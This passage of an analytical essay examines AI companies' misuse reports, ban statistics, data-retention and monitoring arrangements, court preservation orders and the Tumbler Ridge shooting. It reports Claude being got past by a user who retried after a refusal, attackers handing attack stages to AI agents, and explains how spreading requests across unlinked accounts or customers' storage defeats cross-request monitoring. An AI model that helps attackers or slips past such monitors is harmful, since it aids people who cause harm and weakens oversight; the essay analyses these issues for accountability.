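| About 70 fake news sites traced to a French advertising agency | Two | Little engagement outside the network |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Two | No breakout; Anthropic could not verify the operators' own view counts |
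| Writers for Russian state media | Not rated | One post with about 2,000 views; other text went on air |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Three | Sympathetic channels carried the material |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several platforms, but no wider audience |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Two | The group's own media; engagement unknown |
| Political posts in Kenya | One | Fake accounts and local influencers only |
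| Campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates | Three | Activity on several platforms; no confirmed effect on policy |

The ratings are useful, but they don't support close comparison. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. It put the French network in Category Two on much the same finding. The ratings still support the company's observation that most of this material found little or no real audience. The exceptions were operations that could put their text on an established radio or television station.

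Anthropic also reports some of its own failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on potential troublemakers, but the user tried again and got a list of ten private citizens whom the authorities should "control". In another, Claude helped "across many sessions without intervention". Two Iranian units obtained a good deal of surveillance software from Claude, although it refused their openly stated requests for profiling and propaganda. The report doesn't give the number of attempts that Claude refused, so readers can't calculate how often the safeguards work.

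Several other omissions protect people outside the company. Anthropic doesn't name the airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records, or the technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. It discloses the least about the five biological cases. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform. Withholding the details is reasonable, but it leaves readers with almost nothing to assess except Anthropic's opinion that the research was worrying.

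### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published statistics on a larger group of users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each user had done. The analysts extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from these summaries and matched them to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

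Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The analysts also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for how threatening the actor was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. If a user with obvious criminal intent builds working malware but investigators find no victim, multiplying would put the risk at zero, while adding still produces a score high enough to attract attention. The analysts acknowledge that their score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

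By this measure, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are increasingly using AI inside the networks they have broken into, not just to prepare attacks, because the search for valid accounts on a compromised network became 8.9 per cent more common while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

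There are further reasons to treat the increase with care. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed. If many accounts scored just below medium risk, a fairly small change in behaviour would have been enough to move them up. The scores seem bunched, since the average for the year was 46.8 and even the 54 accounts that used lateral movement averaged only 56.4.

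The analysts chose these 832 accounts from a larger number banned for cyber misuse because Anthropic had enough detail on them to map their methods. Four-fifths of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. That may reflect attackers' preferences, but a long programming session also leaves far more to analyse than a few questions to a chatbot. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample chosen for its detailed records can't establish that.

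Some findings look more robust. When the analysts left technical skill out of the score, the ranking of the 832 accounts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new rankings. Skill also made little difference to how many techniques people used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled. This is decent evidence that the number of techniques no longer reveals much about an attacker's ability, at least among attackers whom Anthropic catches.

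### 11.4 million bans and a few dozen cases

Anthropic publishes the total number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. Its latest total is 11.4 million for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The totals for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) were lower still.

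| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The September report contains a few dozen cases, far fewer than these totals, though the comparison is a little unfair because one case can involve thousands of accounts. Anthropic gives account numbers for four of the companies it accuses of copying its models. Together they used roughly 12,000 accounts, about a thousandth of the number Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic bans as many accounts in about 20 minutes as the June study covered.

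Most of the 11.4 million were probably nothing like the cases in the report. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's page for early 2025 mentioned only the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The broader wording can't explain the sudden jump, because it already applied to the figure for late 2025. A more likely cause is the resellers who, according to Anthropic, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards to serve customers in places such as China. Anthropic doesn't break down the headline figure by reason, so this is a guess.

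Writing up every ban would make no sense, partly because some are overturned on appeal. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and a public accusation is much harder to reverse. But the company could, without exposing anyone, publish how many accounts it banned for fraud, hacking or planning violence. The public would learn more about the scale of misuse from those figures than from another dozen case studies.

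OpenAI counts networks and not accounts. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024.

### How the selection distorts the picture

The published cases probably include too many people who described their plans to the chatbot, because careless users are easier to catch. The Iranian propagandists, for example, used foreign phone numbers to hide their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because skilled actors make their requests look like ordinary research. Investigators can sometimes detect these disguised requests by looking at many conversations together.

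A company that chooses its most unusual cases to publish will make misuse look more inventive than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have described attackers' methods quite differently. In October 2025 OpenAI described threat actors who added AI to their existing methods to save time and avoid errors. In September 2026 Anthropic described groups that handed whole stages of an attack to AI agents, although it said none of them relied on an entirely new technique. Models improved a great deal in those eleven months, which may account for most of the difference, but readers can't tell how much comes from the way each company chose its cases.

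Geography also skews the published cases. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so users there are breaking the rules and have to disguise their connection, which gives investigators an extra reason to look. None of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported originated in the United States. That may be accurate, and the nine do include operations from countries friendly to the United States, among them France and Turkey. But Twitter and Meta removed a pro-American network in 2022, and outside researchers could describe it because the platforms gave them the data. If an AI company found a similar operation and decided not to publish it, no one outside the company would know.

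The misuse reports that AI companies publish are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how common it is or who does most of it. One well-described scam can be enough for a bank to learn what to look for. But counting case studies wouldn't help a government find out whether AI-assisted fraud doubled last year.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations around the world. According to Anthropic, the AI carried out most of the operation, and people intervened only at a few important points. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, soon objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Without them, a ministry could not search its own records for the attackers, and another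 security company could not confirm that the campaign had taken place.

Anthropic had also limited the evidence it published in its August 2025 report. It printed simulated versions of a criminal's instructions and ransom notes instead of the originals, and shared technical indicators only with "key partners".

Withholding the indicators has a reasonable defence. A state-backed group may learn from a published list which of its servers investigators have found. The November attackers also relied on freely available security-testing software, which leaves fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. Indicators can be shared privately with the organisations most at risk without giving the attackers the same information. But private sharing doesn't help outsiders check whether the account is true, and Anthropic could have published some indicators later, once they were no longer useful to the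 attackers.

The September 2026 report answers much of the objection. It lists internet addresses, domains or other traces for many of the operations, including the hacking group ShinyHunters and the Russian spies who had Claude rebuild their malware. For the French network, it prints a sample of the fake news sites and says the full list is available separately. It also preserves copies of some published posts, so readers can see that the text appeared. Several cases, including the surveillance system in Mali, still have no list. For some of the Chinese surveillance cases, the "indicators" are mainly descriptions of targets and document templates, which another company would find hard to search for.

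Outside evidence also supports parts of the report. Microsoft had independently described the thefts from hotel guests. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product from S2T, the company Anthropic connects to the profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf. These matches make it unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the operations.

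But neither the indicators nor the outside reports can settle how much of the November campaign's work the AI did, which is what critics doubted most. An internet address in a victim's records can show that an intruder was there, but not whether a person or a model typed the commands. Guru and colleagues later gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. They explained that it used 30 techniques, as many as some low-risk accounts, and that the attackers stood out because they let Claude chain the stages together. This makes Anthropic's claim clearer but doesn't confirm it, because the score comes from the same company and the same private records.

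Someone independent would have to read the conversations to test the claim. Twitter set a precedent when it gave the Stanford Internet Observatory early access to its data. An AI company could let an outside analyst read the records of one important case on similar terms, with victims' details removed. This would be slow and expensive, but it would probably improve the company's credibility more than publishing a longer list of addresses.

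Such a review would also be fairer to the accused. Anthropic publicly links named firms in France, Turkey and elsewhere to deceptive campaigns, and the case studies contain no reply from the firms.

### Do the reports serve the companies' own interests?

The November report drew this criticism too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on social media to a senator alarmed by the report. He claimed that the people behind such studies wanted to scare the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

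Reporting a dangerous attack can also make a company's product look powerful and help sell defences against such attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the company's November 2026 threat report and promoted a security product that runs on Gemini. In September Anthropic said that Zhipu had given up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model, because the safeguards were too strong, and had turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's. That may well be true, but it also promotes Fable and its safeguards.

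OpenAI's June report on data centres is the clearest example of a company reporting misuse that affects its own business interests. OpenAI needs enormous data centres, and many Americans don't want them nearby. The company reported that Chinese operators had posed as ordinary Americans and used ChatGPT to make comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership" and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A reader who saw only those phrases might think a foreign power was behind the opposition to data centres.

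OpenAI's findings don't support that conclusion. It gave the activity a low rating, Category One, and said that most of the posts it found drew little or no observable engagement. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns and linking to genuine news stories. The case for publishing rested on what the operators were trying out rather than what they had achieved. OpenAI compared the activity with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign mining companies, another industry that Beijing considered strategic. That is a legitimate reason to warn people, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University later found some of the same posts in X's network, with no engagement. The report would have been easier to weigh if OpenAI had given the number of posts and accounts. OpenAI also says in one place that the material appeared on several social media platforms, but in another it bases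 the low rating on activity on just one.

In the same report, OpenAI defends itself against a different accusation. A network on X had been claiming that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, which OpenAI calls "entirely false". OpenAI found no sign that these accounts had used its models to write their posts. It tied them to the Chinese operators because the two sets of accounts reposted or quoted some of the same material, and because most of the accounts were new and had few followers. The connection is plausible, but the accounts apparently hadn't misused ChatGPT, so OpenAI was using a report on misuse partly to answer its critics. Readers had to take its word that the data was safe.

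Companies have the most at stake when they write about *distillation*, which means training one AI model on a better one's answers. This is normal when the better model's owner agrees, but Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it covertly and on an industrial scale. OpenAI has complained about it since early 2025. In February 2026 Google reported more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

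Anthropic's figures in September were far larger. It accused seven Chinese companies, and attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. It said SenseTime had bought records of conversations from outside vendors, and MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company to collect them. The report presents these cases alongside operations against dissidents and biological research with possible military uses, although they most directly harm Anthropic, which loses part of its lead over competitors.

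Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk. It says its research found that a model trained on exchanges with Claude can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those exchanges contain little about either subject, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. The claim about safeguards is easy to believe, because training on a model's answers doesn't transfer the monitoring around it. The claim about dangerous abilities needs published experiments to support it, and the report doesn't include any. Only Anthropic holds the account data it used to attribute the copying to particular companies. Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints, which show that the practice exists but not that Anthropic has identified the right companies or that its totals are correct.

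The disclosure did serve some people with no stake in Anthropic's success. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi also fed their users' conversations into it. The material included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, among them credentials for a Russian government database. The customers didn't know that another company was receiving their information, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot ever told its customers.

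## How long is the evidence kept, and who holds it?

After a provider bans the imaginary fraud ring, it may hold four kinds of record: the prompts and outputs, the account and payment data, the investigators' notes, and the classifier scores, which are automated estimates of how likely each exchange was to be misuse.

### What a ban leaves behind

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives three main retention periods for people on personal plans. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If the automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. The company may keep chats longer if the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations", and that last exception would cover almost any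 case serious enough to investigate.

A flag is enough to trigger the longer retention periods, even if the account is never banned. If a novelist's murder scene sets off a classifier, Anthropic may keep the scene for two years, then keep the score without the text for another five. The score could still help the company recognise a returning threat actor or study how its classifiers perform, but nobody could reread the scene to check whether the classifier was right.

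Anthropic gives no specific retention period for account data, payment data or investigators' notes. It says only that it keeps personal data for as long as reasonably necessary.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models send their requests through an API, an interface between one piece of software and another. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of this traffic for up to 30 days. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

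| Record | Anthropic, personal plans | OpenAI, API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in the abuse logs |
| Flagged conversations | Up to 2 years | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | Same as the conversations |

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to publish a retention period specifically for banned accounts. OpenAI kept the conversations of a user it banned in Canada who later committed a mass shooting, so a ban at OpenAI doesn't automatically lead to deletion. A banned user has no obvious way to find out how long the company will keep their conversations.

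Under zero data retention, there may be almost no record of misuse. OpenAI offers the arrangement only to customers it has approved, and makes them responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. It still keeps images that may show child abuse. Otherwise, its automated systems can check each request as it arrives, but under the original form of the arrangement they can't compare it with requests from previous days.

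### Forty requests over ten days

A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that a threat actor sends a chatbot four requests a day for ten days. Each request is only slightly suspicious: a malicious user is 1.5 times as likely to send it as an ordinary user. Before seeing any of them, the provider puts the odds of misuse at one in a million. Each request multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* requests they are

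odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × 1.5ⁿ

One day's four requests multiply the odds by about 5, to 5 in a million, which is too low for any sensible company to investigate. All forty requests together multiply the odds by about 11 million, raising them to 11 to 1, or a probability of roughly 92 per cent.

| What the provider can examine together | Requests | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | 1 | 1.5 in a million |
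| One day | 4 | 5 in a million |
| Ten days on one of five unlinked accounts | 8 | 26 in a million |
| One week | 28 | 1 to 12 |
| All ten days | 40 | 11 to 1 |

The odds rise above even on the ninth day. A company that deleted each request after a week would never reach even odds, because from then on it would delete four old requests each day as it received four new ones.

If the actor spreads the requests over five accounts, each account sends only eight, and the provider sees five users who all look harmless. The provider has to discover that the accounts belong together, perhaps from a shared payment card or internet address, while it still has the earlier requests. Keeping the conversations for another year wouldn't help by itself, so account data can matter as much as the conversations.

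The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the user is malicious, we can learn nothing about one request from another. Real requests are rarely independent. For example, a student with one unusual security assignment might send all forty. If every four requests amount to one piece of evidence, the forty count as ten, and the odds are only 58 in a million. Even if the odds were 11 to 1, about one in twelve users with that score would be innocent, so someone should probably read the conversations before banning anybody.

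The arithmetic uses only the factor of 1.5 for each request, so in principle a company could keep forty numbers and delete the words, which would be much better for privacy. But the right number for a request may depend on what came before it. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The later question looks much more suspicious if the system can reread the earlier one.

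### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly over who should store those earlier questions. On 9 June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. The first were Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners, and the widely available Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The rule applied on every platform that offered them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It affected only organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept conversations from personal plans.

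Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. An espionage or extortion campaign may involve a long series of tasks that each look ordinary. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

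Under the rule, no one at Anthropic can read the retained conversations by default. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. The company deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data.

Many businesses still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That probably overstates the legal problem, since the GDPR allows companies to store personal data for a justified purpose. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a more convincing account. Each additional company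 that holds data requires notices to customers, new contracts and another set of security checks. Strict rules may also govern who can see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be authorized.

In a risk report that August, which Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. But it called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". About a week later, its main competitor announced that it would not adopt such a rule.

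### Two ways to leave the data with the customer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. The customer keeps the prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and if they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the conversations, even flagged ones, unless the customer shares them, for instance to support an appeal. OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys.

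The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted the next day that the company had been developing a similar system with more than 100 customers. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. With this system too, the conversations can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. The alerts go directly to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. The Stack noted that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so the 30-day limit may no longer apply.

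The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic temporarily gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This is hard to reconcile with calling retention essential a few weeks earlier. The real-time classifiers still ran, but for those customers Anthropic gave up monitoring across requests, which was the whole reason for the rule. Commercial pressure is a likely explanation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company may also have judged that a few months of weaker monitoring at well-known banks carried little risk.

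Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. An alert now takes the form of a "Safety Case". Pogorelec explains that customers can feed it into their existing security software and that it contains no prompts or responses. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft's platform is not yet available.

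Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for every model it lists, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Reports that Anthropic had dropped this rule were partly right, because eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications while they move to the new system. Anthropic can withdraw that option if someone abuses it.

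OpenAI has also qualified the position it announced in August, and now reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then move them to "Private Retention", which keeps encrypted content on OpenAI's servers that no person may read unless the law requires it. It can instead impose "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read whatever the classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Both companies can therefore hold the evidence themselves, though only Anthropic does so by default for its strongest models.

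| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Can the provider's staff read flagged ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes, a few approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Only if the customer shares them |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
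| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Since September, his description of OpenAI's design has largely fit Anthropic's new design too. Gogia also pointed out that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer.

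### What can a provider report if it can't read the conversations?

Anthropic could not investigate a customer on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the way it investigated most of the cases in its September report. Its real-time classifiers might block individual requests, but its investigators would need the customer's help or a tip from elsewhere to learn what the user was trying to do. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention giving its investigators a copy of the alerts.

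How much this matters depends on who is misusing the account. If a criminal has stolen an employee's login, the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate. It can also check things that Anthropic can't, such as whether the employee was on holiday at the time. Sending the alert to the customer is probably best in such cases. Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic, and the banks it worked with already monitor their own staff for similar reasons.

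If an employee misuses the system on purpose, the customer might dismiss the person and tell nobody, much as a provider can ban a user quietly. The customer would have the same motives as a provider for saying nothing, and would also want to avoid a story about its own staff. Another bank facing the same trick would then learn nothing from the first bank's experience.

The worst case is a customer that is itself the threat actor, because the alert would then warn the wrongdoer. Eligibility checks make this unlikely for a large bank, but some of the propaganda in Anthropic's September report came from commercial firms, including an advertising agency. Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude extend zero data retention to their own business customers, which could put the records even further from anyone with a reason to disclose them. OpenAI's design handles this problem better,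 because the category and severity of an alert may be enough to cut a customer off, though they would not be enough to write a case study or convince the police.

Evidence in separate places is also harder to combine. If a thief uses stolen logins at five companies and sends eight requests from each, each company's storage holds the equivalent of one unlinked account from the example, at 26 in a million. Anthropic designed the system to find patterns across sessions and accounts, but didn't explain in its announcement whether the software can connect activity across different customers' storage. If it can't, the separation that helps protect each customer's secrets also prevents the software from combining the evidence that would have revealed the thief.

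Mistakes are another difficulty. Anthropic accepts that a person who reads a flagged conversation can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and many customers wanted that person to be one of their own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security managers that they now have to staff the alert queue. A large bank can do that, but a small law firm may leave the alerts unread. OpenAI staff might have to decide on a ban based only on a category and a severity rating. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems.

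None of this affects personal accounts, so Anthropic and OpenAI should still have cases to report. But their public reports will probably contain less about misuse inside large organisations, which wouldn't be evidence that such misuse has become rarer. The companies could reduce this loss of information by asking customers to agree in advance to share the records of serious cases, with confidential material removed. They could also publish the number of alerts in each category.

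### The case for deleting

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more personal data than an organisation needs for a stated purpose. It is part of European data protection law, and a good rule elsewhere. A provider can still keep evidence of fraud, but it needs a reason for keeping each kind of record and a limit on how long. Keeping everybody's conversations briefly and flagged ones for longer is a fairly reasonable way to apply the principle, if the classifiers don't flag too many innocent people. Anthropic's help pages explain why the company needs to look at more than one request at a time, but not why it needs 30 days rather than 14 or 60.

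Keeping evidence for a shorter period limits the damage from a break-in. If traffic is steady, a two-year archive holds about 24 times as many conversations as a 30-day one. Flagged conversations may be especially damaging if stolen, since the file kept on a hacker may include working passwords. If customers hold the data, a thief can't steal all of it from one place, but some customers will guard it less well than the provider would.

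A provider may sincerely promise that only a handful of reviewers will ever open a conversation, but that promise doesn't bind a judge or a hostile government. Deletion protects someone who has told a chatbot about being in the country illegally better than any access log does. This is the strongest reason to be wary of storing conversations in case they turn out to matter.

Deletion protects people, however, only if the company is free to delete.

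### Courts and regulators that forbid deletion

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats, even when users asked it to. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that the order was meant to help establish whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence that users had infringed copyright. If people who used ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining chats would understate the infringement.

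OpenAI asked the court to reconsider the order. The judge refused because it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the law firm Duane Morris. The order stayed in place while the parties argued about it, and millions of people with no part in the lawsuit could no longer have their chats erased.

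The two sides agreed to wind the order down, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep new material had ended on 26 September. It still had to preserve what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI complained that the newspaper was still demanding user data from April to September.

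The demand for users' conversations continued after the order ended. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and in early December refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported the judge's view that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, because identifying details would be removed and a protective order restricted use of the logs. Because of that restriction, the disclosure resembles Twitter's arrangement with vetted researchers more than Twitter's public archive.

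In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* identifies the legal basis as the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission supervise very large online platforms.

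The Commission was extending a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who summed up the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them". The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* described the step as preventive and noted that the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok.

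The New York Times order mainly preserved what users had typed and received, while the Grok order also aimed to preserve evidence of what the company itself knew and did. Records of misuse often also document a provider's own failures, which can give the provider a selfish reason to delete them, unrelated to privacy. The Commission later opened an investigation. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents might show whether anyone at X believed that rating.

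The Commission had still not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The retention order expires at the end of the month, so unless the Commission extends it again, X's duty under the order may end before the investigation does.

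## When should the police or the victims be told?

When OpenAI banned a Canadian user in June 2025, it kept the user's conversations but told nobody outside the company. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits, many of which argue that it should have called the police.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the company should tell the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed staff considered a referral. They decided against it, and the company closed the account.

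On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, and by 21 February Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) had made the earlier ban widely known. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI searched for it and found a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed this account, so the ban had closed only one of the shooter's accounts, and it had not warned anyone.

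Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later the company's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence. She said that reviewers in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and that the case therefore fell below the company's threshold. She added that under its newer rules OpenAI would refer the same account if it were found today. The company promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and further work on its criteria.

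Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter published in full on 24 April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account" (Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026).

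### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

Victims and their families then filed seven lawsuits in April. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed another 30. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September, and the local school district has also sued.

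The September complaints made a new and more serious claim, that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the RCMP but the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI strongly denies this, and no court has tested either version.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
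| Did staff think about telling the police? | Yes, they considered it | Reviewers found a credible threat and recommended it |
| Why did nobody call? | The conversations did not meet the threshold | Managers feared the political and public-relations consequences |
| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, had no part in it | Lehane or a subordinate decided, and Altman approved |
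| Would a call have helped? | Much of the evidence on causes is in British Columbia | "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" |

It is hard to say whether a report from OpenAI to the police would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with the shooter several times, and had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act, so they had reason to take a report seriously. But those earlier contacts had not prevented the attack, and one more might not have either.

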